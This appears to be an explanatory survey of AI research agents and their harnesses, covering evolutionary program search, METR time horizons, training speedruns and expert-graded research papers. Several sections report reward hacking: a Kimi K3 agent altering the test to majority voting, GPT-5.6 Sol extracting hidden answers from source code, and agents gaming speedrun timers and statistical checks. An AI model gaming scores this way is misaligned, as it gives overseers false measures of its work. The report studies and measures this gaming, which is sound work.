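Autoresearch discards any edit that doesn't improve the score immediately, so it can't pass through a worse program on the way to a better one. AlphaEvolve keeps many programs at once:

1. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
2. The harness picks a program from its database to improve. It puts this in a prompt with the task description, some earlier programs and their scores.
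3. A language model writes a modified version.
4. The evaluator runs the new version, within a time limit, and scores it.
5. The harness ranks the results and adds the best correct programs to the database. If the database is full, it deletes others.
6. The process returns to step 2.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection. If the harness ranked programs by score alone, close copies of the top-scoring program could soon fill the database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes keeping programs varied by evolving separate populations ("islands") and by weighing traits such as length as well as score. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) also uses diversity to help decide which programs to keep. A wrong score can do more lasting damage here than in a single comparison, because the harness may use the faulty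 program as a parent for many others.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) tested an open-source harness of this kind with parts switched off. One task was to pack 32 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. Using Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, the full harness scored 2.93956, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.93794, and no reduced version beat AlphaEvolve. With 26 circles, a simple baseline eventually matched the full harness but needed more than twice as many evaluations.

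The benefit of a stronger model varied even among similar geometry problems. Replacing Qwen with Google's Gemini 2.5 made almost no difference on the circle problems. On two hexagon-packing problems, Gemini did better than Qwen, and AlphaEvolve beat both.

Other developers have changed what happens before or during each attempt. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that adding literature research raised the best score on a circle-packing task from 2.735 to 2.981, and on a molecular prediction task from 0.797 to 0.815. In *CVEvolve* (2026), the agent can inspect the data, write tests and revise its program several times within one round. On held-out data from a scientific data-processing problem, its program had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.23 for OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve with a fixed sequence of steps. The size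 of the advantage is uncertain because developers tested their own additions in both comparisons, and the second compares one selected program from each system.

### The Agentic Scientist: parallel agents under a controller

The Agentic Scientist covers more of the research process, from a written brief to a finished paper. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, published by the company Sakana AI in October, describe these steps:

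1. Agents turn the brief into a starting program, a program that scores candidates during the search and, usually, another for the final test. A judge agent checks that the two scoring programs are independent and use different data. Researchers can also write these programs themselves.
2. A controller assigns research cycles to several workers, each with its own copy of the files. At the start of a cycle, one agent reads the earlier results and writes a testable hypothesis, a plan and a rubric, which is a list of requirements that the experiment must meet.
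3. A second agent carries out the plan within a fixed number of evaluations. Its program becomes the worker's new best if it is correct and scores higher.
4. The worker shares its conclusions with the others, and the next cycle begins.
5. After the search, agents study the best program, partly through ablations, which are experiments that remove one change at a time to find out which ones mattered.
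6. A writer agent drafts the paper and links its claims to their sources. An audit agent, which can read the files but not change them, looks for exaggerated or contradictory claims, and the writer revises the draft.

The rubric has limited power. A program can become the worker's best without passing every rubric item, because the harness chooses the best program separately from the score. A rubric also covers only what someone thought to include. In one experiment, agents tried to improve the training of Qwen2.5-Math, a small mathematics model. In two of three runs with Kimi K3, the agent also changed the test, letting the trained model answer each question several times and take a majority vote. This raises the score without improving the training. The task description did not require the test to stay fixed, and neither the rubrics nor the evaluator caught the change. Lange and colleagues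 found it by inspecting the runs.

They used the same task to test parts of the harness, running each version three times with Claude Opus 4.7. Extra workers and shared memory seemed mainly to save time. Two workers matched a single worker's best score in less than half the time, but four brought no further improvement. Workers that shared a memory progressed faster than workers that did not. Their final scores were not significantly different, though a modest difference could easily go undetected with only three runs.

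The best programs the search found scored up to 68.0% on test questions the agents had never used, compared with 47.8% for the original. They did this mostly by combining known techniques from recent papers.

Researchers used a development version to help produce a paper that the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted, but they still had to correct the draft before submitting it. They removed citations that did not support the text and changed a claim that one method "significantly exceeds" another to say that the two performed on par.

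### Keeping track of hypotheses and beliefs

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a harness called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol for research questions that ask for an explanation. The agent enters each hypothesis in a register, with a testable prediction and its estimate of the probability that the hypothesis is true. It can change that probability only by attaching evidence. The software lets it mark a hypothesis as supported if the probability is 80% or above and as refuted if it is 20% or below. The agent can shelve the rest if it gives a reason. It can also refine or merge hypotheses that have evidence attached. Nothing in the register can be deleted, so a researcher can later trace how each conclusion arose. The investigation ends after three consecutive rounds without a tool call.

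Takahara and Mizoguchi asked GPT-5.5 which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favours in several families of compounds, and why. For one family, the agent gave a textbook electronic explanation a 50% chance of being true, then lowered this to 14% after testing it. Its estimate for a revised version fell from 58% to 18%, and the agent turned to other exceptions to its main rule.

They compared this agent with one that had the same model and computing tools but worked by making a plan, carrying it out and planning again. Over three runs, the second agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. Part of this difference comes from how updates were counted. The first agent had a tool for recording changes of belief, and each use counted automatically, while the second could only mention them in ordinary text and may have updated its beliefs without recording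 a probability. The experiment also didn't compare the quality of the agents' answers, so the protocol's clearest benefit is that people can inspect the reasoning.

The agent still judges its own evidence. No hypothesis that started above 70% was overturned, which could mean that the agent was right to favour those hypotheses or that it didn't test them hard enough.

The protocol's results also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 produced an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and settled all of them. GPT-5.4-mini produced 6.7 and left 36% open. GPT-4.1 produced only four, and in one run it did the computations but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

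### When a harness hides what a model can do

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. The score measures how efficiently a model solves them compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026) traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

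OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long conversation. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but later tests by the benchmark's organiser found a similar effect in a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much it reasoned. With a harness that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across all reasoning settings, and was cheaper to run.

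Whether these scores measure the model fairly depends on the question being asked. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which simplifies comparisons between companies. But OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so removing that reasoning tests them under unusual conditions. MINT Research reports that François Chollet, who created the benchmark, objected to harnesses designed to beat it but accepted general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

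Changing the model also had a large effect on the same benchmark. With the standard harness, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 97% to 100%, which leaves little room to compare harnesses on these games.

### Whether the harness or the model matters more

Results on scientific tasks are more mixed than those on the games. In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 13 pairings of model and harness on 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. In one task, the agent has to decide which of five explanations for a catalyst's stability best fits a large collection of measurements. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, scored the work using expert-written rubrics.

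That same pairing came first with 57.38 points out of 100, and Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness scored 57.31. A gap of 0.07 means nothing, especially when the grader might favour work like its own. Neither model ran in the other's harness, but four other models ran in both:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
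| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |
| Average | 37.1 | 37.2 | −0.1 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by about ten points on average, but some models improved and others got worse, so the two harnesses had almost equal average scores. Differences between models account for about 47% of the variance among these eight scores, and how well each model suits each harness accounts for 53%. Almost none comes from one harness being better in general. Some of that 53% is chance, because Zhang and colleagues could do few repeated runs.

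IdeaHorizon cites a study of more than 25,000 agent runs that attributes 1.5% of the variation in outcomes to the harness and 41.4% to the model. A harness can have a small effect on average and still have a large effect on a particular model, so someone choosing a harness for Gemini 3.5 Flash would care about the 15 points rather than the average.

In the broadest comparison in machine-learning research, the model mattered more than the harness. Lange and colleagues ran 14 pairings of model and coding harness on five tasks, 70 projects in all. An automated reviewer graded the resulting papers, and those produced with newer models generally got higher grades. Changing the harness while keeping the same model made little difference. OpenCode, one of the four harnesses, ranked last with GPT-5.6 Sol but first with Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

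However, all 70 projects ran inside The Agentic Scientist, which already supplied the memory, search and checks, so the comparison gives little evidence of what those parts add. The reviewer was o4-mini, a model from April 2025, and its grades are a weak measure of whether the research was right.

The harness seems to matter most in long tasks where the model would otherwise lose information it needs. Examples are the puzzle games and the search over training settings, where an explicit record of the search made a tiny model competitive. The model seems to matter more when each step is difficult. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to write working code in 87% to 94% of its free edits to the training script, and a record of earlier trials would not fix that. Swapping one capable coding harness for another will usually change less than restoring a model's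 memory.

Stronger models don't necessarily need less support from a harness. Centaur improved when Opus 4.6 replaced the smaller models, and GPT-5.5 made fuller use of the hypothesis register than GPT-4.1 did. GPT-6 Astra partly made up for the limits of the standard ARC harness by inventing a compact notation for the notes it could carry forward, but it still scored far lower than when its reasoning was kept.

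Harnesses have so far done less to improve scientific judgement. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often checked whether their code ran and their files existed, but not whether the result made scientific sense, and then continued with an invalid analysis. MINT Research reports that in a separate test of open-ended AI research, a rerun with a different model and harness reproduced nearly every failure.

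## Experiments in which a program scores the result

When a program checks whether an agent has succeeded, researchers can repeat a task many times and compare models by the same standard. These experiments give the most precise measurements of what research agents can do, though mainly in software, mathematics and the training of small models, where such programs are easiest to write.

### How METR measures time horizons

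METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, now a widely quoted measure of agents' progress. METR had noticed that agents often knew how to do each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together, so it ranked tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people.

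*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for the test that METR adopted in January 2026. The test has 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier.

1. Skilled people attempt each task, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours count as two hours. For 29% of the tasks it lacked usable attempts and relied on an expert's estimate.
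2. The agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve for the probability *p* that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

4. The time horizon is the *t* at which the curve passes through 50%.

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 0.5, the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). When *p* is 0.8, the left-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter. If β were 0.7, the 80% horizon would be about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

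A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore have helped on only some of the tasks. The task times come from people who knew nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the code well might need much less time.

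By May 2026 METR's suite had too few long tasks to test the best models well, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, gives an update with much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the update found that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. That makes sense, because paying several experts to spend a week on each task would be expensive, but it makes the new horizons less certain than the old ones. The update also included a few tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on those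 than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How far the horizons depend on the analysis

Several people have reanalysed METR's data, and the estimated growth rate has proved more robust than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's staff have also tested their own methodological choices, in a January 2026 account of the new task suite and a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions.

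| Change to the analysis | Effect | Who tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Use the larger task suite of January 2026 | Doubling time since 2024 falls from 109 days to 89 | METR |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths | 50% horizons of the best models fall by perhaps 30%, with anything from 0% to 60% possible | METR |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | 50% horizons fall by 10–15% | METR |
| Take account of people's failed attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
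| Assume a systematic error as large as the differences between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3, up or down | ErnestScribbler |

The second and fourth corrections shift the estimate in opposite directions. Noise in the task lengths flattens the fitted curve, so for a model that passes most of the suite, the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length than it should. Leaving out people's failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because those who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished.

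Most of this does not affect the doubling time, because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor too. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look too short and the growth too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

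Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with the formula, which assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They let the data determine the shape of the relationship and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can do three-minute tasks can do many half-hour ones too. Going from a horizon of 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version was better at predicting success on tasks held back from the fit. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so this criticism mainly affects how to read the early part of the trend.

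Sparse data was a bigger weakness in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could have improved its models' horizons by training on similar problems, even without meaning to.

WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, gives an independent check on the trend. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that the horizon on this benchmark rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling roughly every five months. METR's tasks gave GPT-4 a horizon of only four minutes, a sixth of the WeirdML figure. Horizons grow exponentially on both sets of tasks, which is good evidence that the growth is not peculiar to one of them. But doubling every five months means growing about fivefold in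 a year, half as much as METR's latest figure implies, so extrapolating the two curves for several years gives very different answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such extrapolations already far exceed the horizons that OpenAI and Google measure on their own staff's work.

### Rediscovering how to train a small model

Unlike the time horizon, which records whether an agent finished a task, a speedrun measures how good the agent's solution is, so the agent has a reason to keep improving it. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model efficiently. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* used a version with a 124-million-parameter model. The score is the number of training steps the model needs to reach a fixed error on text it has not trained on. The starting script needs 3,290 steps, and the best human entry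 needs 2,600.

Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts by 18 models from mid-2026. Each agent had eight graphics processors and no internet access. It was told that a better method existed but had to find it alone, mostly by changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training.

A single training run can beat the target by luck, so the harness tested each claimed record by training the agent's version eight times, with random starting points that the agent could not change. It accepted the claim only if the average error was below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the nominal target of 3.28. This makes the chance of passing by luck about one in a thousand. An agent that submitted 100 versions, each just short of the target, would still have roughly a 10% chance of getting at least one accepted, but the test is a far better safeguard than autoresearch's rule of keeping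 any improvement, however small.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, Prime Agent harness | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code harness | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
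| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12.3% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

After one day, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap and Opus 5 had closed 36%. Much of Fable's eventual lead came from running three times as long (final column). Prime Intellect reports that these two models lead on any shared budget, whether measured in hours, experiments or tokens. The table shows each model's best run. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued the one that looked most promising after a day, so a typical run would do worse.

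Almost all the models came up with similar ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad result, or after a crash caused by their own bug. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments. They also retested rejected ideas after changing the rest of the program, because a change that does nothing in one version may help in another. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

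The instructions also slightly overstated the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42, they discovered that training the same program from the same starting point gives slightly different results each time, because the processors are not perfectly deterministic. The instructions did not mention this variation, which is much smaller than the variation between starting points. An agent that knows this can compare two programs from one starting point and detect differences it would otherwise miss.

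None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes all resembled published techniques, and the models may well have learnt about some of them in training. Closing most of the gap to the human record therefore shows that an agent can rediscover and combine known improvements, which is easier than finding a new one. Prime Intellect also doubts that methods found this way would necessarily help train large models.

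Earlier in the year, agents did poorly at pushing the frontier at a reasonable cost. METR's July 2026 note on expenditure horizons estimates the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. On the nanoGPT speedrun, each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, compared with an estimated $250,000 for all the human work on the problem. However, The Decoder notes that the newest models in that study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which came well behind Fable 5 and Opus 5 in Prime Intellect's runs.

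METR has since used a restricted version of the speedrun to assess newer models before their release, including Opus 5.5 in its September 2026 evaluation. In its November 2026 evaluation, METR judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based on the model's strong results on this test and on information from Anthropic, which makes both models.

### Whether better models save researchers time

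Giving people the same job and different models tests more directly how much time an agent would save a researcher, which the agent's solo score doesn't measure. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast.

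Random assignment makes this pilot better evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own tools, because any difference in skill between the two groups should be due to chance. But the pilot covers only one task, and an unusually convenient one, since the running time gives quick and unambiguous feedback. It also compares only two models, so it can't show how much either helps over working without AI.

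A saving in time can also sound larger than the improvement in the result. If the last few hours bring only small gains, a group that is slightly ahead throughout will reach the other group's final result hours sooner, even when the two final programs run at nearly the same speed. The difference in program speed at the end of eight hours would be more useful to a researcher with a fixed deadline.

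### Mathematics and theoretical physics

The most impressive results come from fields with precise questions that are hard to answer. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*).

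In *New Math from OpenAI*, AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It therefore made progress on roughly 9% of them. The failures don't weaken a valid proof, so the low success rate matters only for planning and cost.

About 45% of the manuscripts, or some 325, came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes the proof checker Lean. For these, people only need to check that the formal statement is the right one. Lean would reject a proof with a sign error, but mathematicians have to find such errors by reading in the other 400 or so.

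Theoretical physics has no equivalent of Lean for most of its arguments, but many of its calculations end in a formula or a number that can be checked. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 well-defined research calculations whose solutions had never been published, so the model could not have memorised them. It got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

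Several of the model's answers looked wrong at first but turned out to be right when the researchers found errors in the human solutions used as the answer key. A program that only compared answers with the key would have marked them wrong. As models approach the top of a benchmark, errors in the key will account for a growing share of their apparent failures. The test also scores only the final answer, so it gives less assurance about the reasoning than a formal proof does, although a long calculation rarely reaches the right formula by accident.

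### When agents game the score

Score gaming can make a measurement almost meaningless. METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In some cases the model worked out what a hidden test contained, and in one it extracted the expected answer from source code that it was not supposed to see. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

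| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of the three ways to count cheating attempts is correct. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, when it may have just found the shortcut first. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for something nobody wanted. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which determine the horizon of a strong model. METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's other benchmark scores that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

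Agents on speedruns game the measured time rather than the answers. The aim of the CIFAR speedrun is to train a network to recognise small photographs with 94% accuracy in the shortest time. Agents have moved work to before the timer starts, resubmitted the same program hoping to get a faster machine, and let the processor cool down before a timed run. These tactics lower the measured time without making the training more efficient. Claude Fable 5 improved on the record by about 22% according to the harness's timer, but with the gaming removed, its best run was 7.6% faster.

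That 7.6% was a real improvement. Fable 5 started training on shrunken images and moved to full size later, a technique that others had used on larger photographs but not in public CIFAR speedruns. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had both considered the idea without trying it. An agent can produce a good idea and an inflated score in the same program, so people have to take the program apart to learn how much of the gain is real.

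Designers can make it harder to game the score. In Prime Intellect's earlier speedruns, some models exploited the statistical test by varying how many training runs they counted. The fixed set of eight runs prevented this, and another model that audited the later speedruns every hour found no cheating in hundreds of reports. These measures worked for one task with one score, whereas METR's suite has 228 tasks, each with its own possible weaknesses.

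### Code that passes its tests

An AI agent can pass the tests without cheating and still produce work that isn't usable. The tests in a coding benchmark check whether a program behaves correctly on certain inputs. Maintainers also want code that others can read, that fits the rest of the project and that doesn't break something the tests don't cover. In 2025, METR compared automatic scoring with human review and found that code which passed its tests was often not usable as it stood. Those models are now old, so METR repeated the comparison with newer agents. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) reported that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of problems from real software projects.

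On that basis, an agent that passes the tests on 70% of the problems would produce an acceptable change on about 35%. That lower figure is not a fixed limit on what agents can do. A human programmer's first version often needs changes too, and METR suggests that agents could become more useful with feedback or better instructions. Maintainers can easily describe many of their objections, so a harness could pass their comments to the agent and ask for another version. But this would put a person back in the loop, and the automatic score does not count their time.

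In late 2026, high test scores still did not guarantee usable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI needed done. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

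## Experiments in which experts judge open-ended research

Code that passes its tests can still be unusable, and an open-ended question often has no test. Someone then has to read the agent's work and judge its quality. That can take an expert days per project, so the experiments are small, and the main ones all date from the summer and autumn of 2026. They cover decisions that tasks scored by a program mostly leave out, such as what to try, what evidence would settle the question and when to abandon an approach.

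### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, works on it without access to the paper, and writes up its answer. That paper's authors then grade the write-up as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or recall it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

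The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about personas, the habitual styles and behaviours of a language model, such as cheerfulness or caution. The agent had to find out whether changing the model's parameters can control its persona, treating each trait as a direction of change in those parameters. It had to supply a method, evidence on whether the traits can be combined independently, and a test on a behaviour the model had not been trained for.

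The other paper was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. A hospital might use one to predict which patients will need to return, and its accuracy could fall unnoticed as the mix of patients changed. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect such a fall before anyone knew the true outcomes, without going off when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm also had to use a property specific to this type of model, so that the same idea would work less well, or not at all, on an ordinary model.

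The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in a harness called OpenClaw. For each paper, it had $3,000 of model credit, a separate GPU budget, its own virtual machine and full internet access. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought were large enough.

The agents could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to an internal reviewer, a separate agent that received only the finished PDF and a conference review form. They had five days. Both agents handed in drafts that the internal reviewer had rated "Weak Reject", along with plans for what they would do with more time, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day. The researchers also fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite of each paper, but otherwise the agents worked without help.

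### The original authors' verdict

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

On the TabPFN question, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked as an alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent then proposed an alarm that did not depend on the type of model, but Nguyen found it very close to published methods. The alarm beat two established detectors on data the agent had altered. On real changes in data, its score for telling harmful changes from harmless ones fell from 0.76 to 0.60,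 where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The personas paper had a similar weakness. In its own results, changing the parameters controlled a persona no better than an existing technique, which steers the model's internal activity while it runs. David Africa, the reviewer, could not tell what practical or scientific problem the new approach solved.

Both reviewers also praised the agents' literature searches and first hypotheses, which resembled the reviewers' own early ideas. Africa thought it was significant that a model trained to imitate the style of a misbehaving AI picked up the style without the misbehaviour.

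The agents handled the engineering better than most of the project's collaborators had expected. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 collaborators before the experiment, and 9 of the 11 who answered the relevant question predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. Instead, the agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and solved every technical problem except the bug in OpenClaw itself. Seven of the 11 also expected the agents to report results selectively. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs or the code, and the agents regularly dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

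### Five recurring failures

Kirgis and colleagues traced the rejections to five problems, starting with the agents' poor sense of what a publishable paper requires. In the personas project, the agent hand-picked five traits and measured success mainly by counting words in the model's output that appeared on a list for each trait. A model trained on formal text will use more words from a list of formal words, so this measure is close to circular. The findings did not hold when the agent expanded the set to ten traits.

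The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination. The internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and its reports contained many of the objections the human experts later raised. But the reports mixed serious flaws with trivial ones, and the agents gave both about the same weight. When a report criticised the design of an experiment, the agents usually added a caveat or narrowed the claim instead of designing a better experiment. Africa wrote in a progress report that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

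Neither agent backtracked far enough when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 100-plus hours on a paper arguing that the required kind of alarm could not exist. The task required a paper and gave the agents no way to abstain, which may have encouraged this negative one. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours, when its first idea produced some positive results.

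The agents also used their resources poorly. They often checked their spending and the time remaining, but each left more than half of its model credit unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after the internal reviewer had rejected the paper again. An agent could revise a whole paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models trained on human writing have little sense of what an agent can do in an hour.

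Finally, the agents followed their instructions less and less as the days passed. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, and the conference can reject a submission for that without reviewing it. One agent never used its credit for the best outside reviewing tool.

The harness may have contributed to this last problem. The OpenClaw bug forced it to restart the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN project and five times in the other, and the agent lost context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the run with more restarts did not produce a clearly worse paper, but that comparison is weak because there was only one run on each question.

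A reliable automatic judge of research would be very useful for training agents, but this experiment can't show whether the internal reviewer is one. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they would need some good papers to tell the difference. The internal reviewer was also too lenient, mostly choosing "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

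### A second model, and the limits of two papers

To find out whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. They added an outer loop that restarted the agent, with a fresh review of its paper, whenever it stopped with time and money left. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Its experiments were again too small, its contribution was not new and some of its figures were badly formatted. It did test its ideas on a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

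More reasoning helped somewhat. In pilot runs without it, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and produced papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues did not send them to the original authors. A better harness might also help, but it isn't obvious how to build one. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their harness using the pilot logs, it made sweeping changes based on a single run and didn't fix the main problems.

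Two failures in two attempts are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. The collaborators' median estimate gave a paper a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that were right, and the outcomes were independent, both papers would still fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The reviews are more informative than the count because they show that neither paper came close to a weak acceptance.

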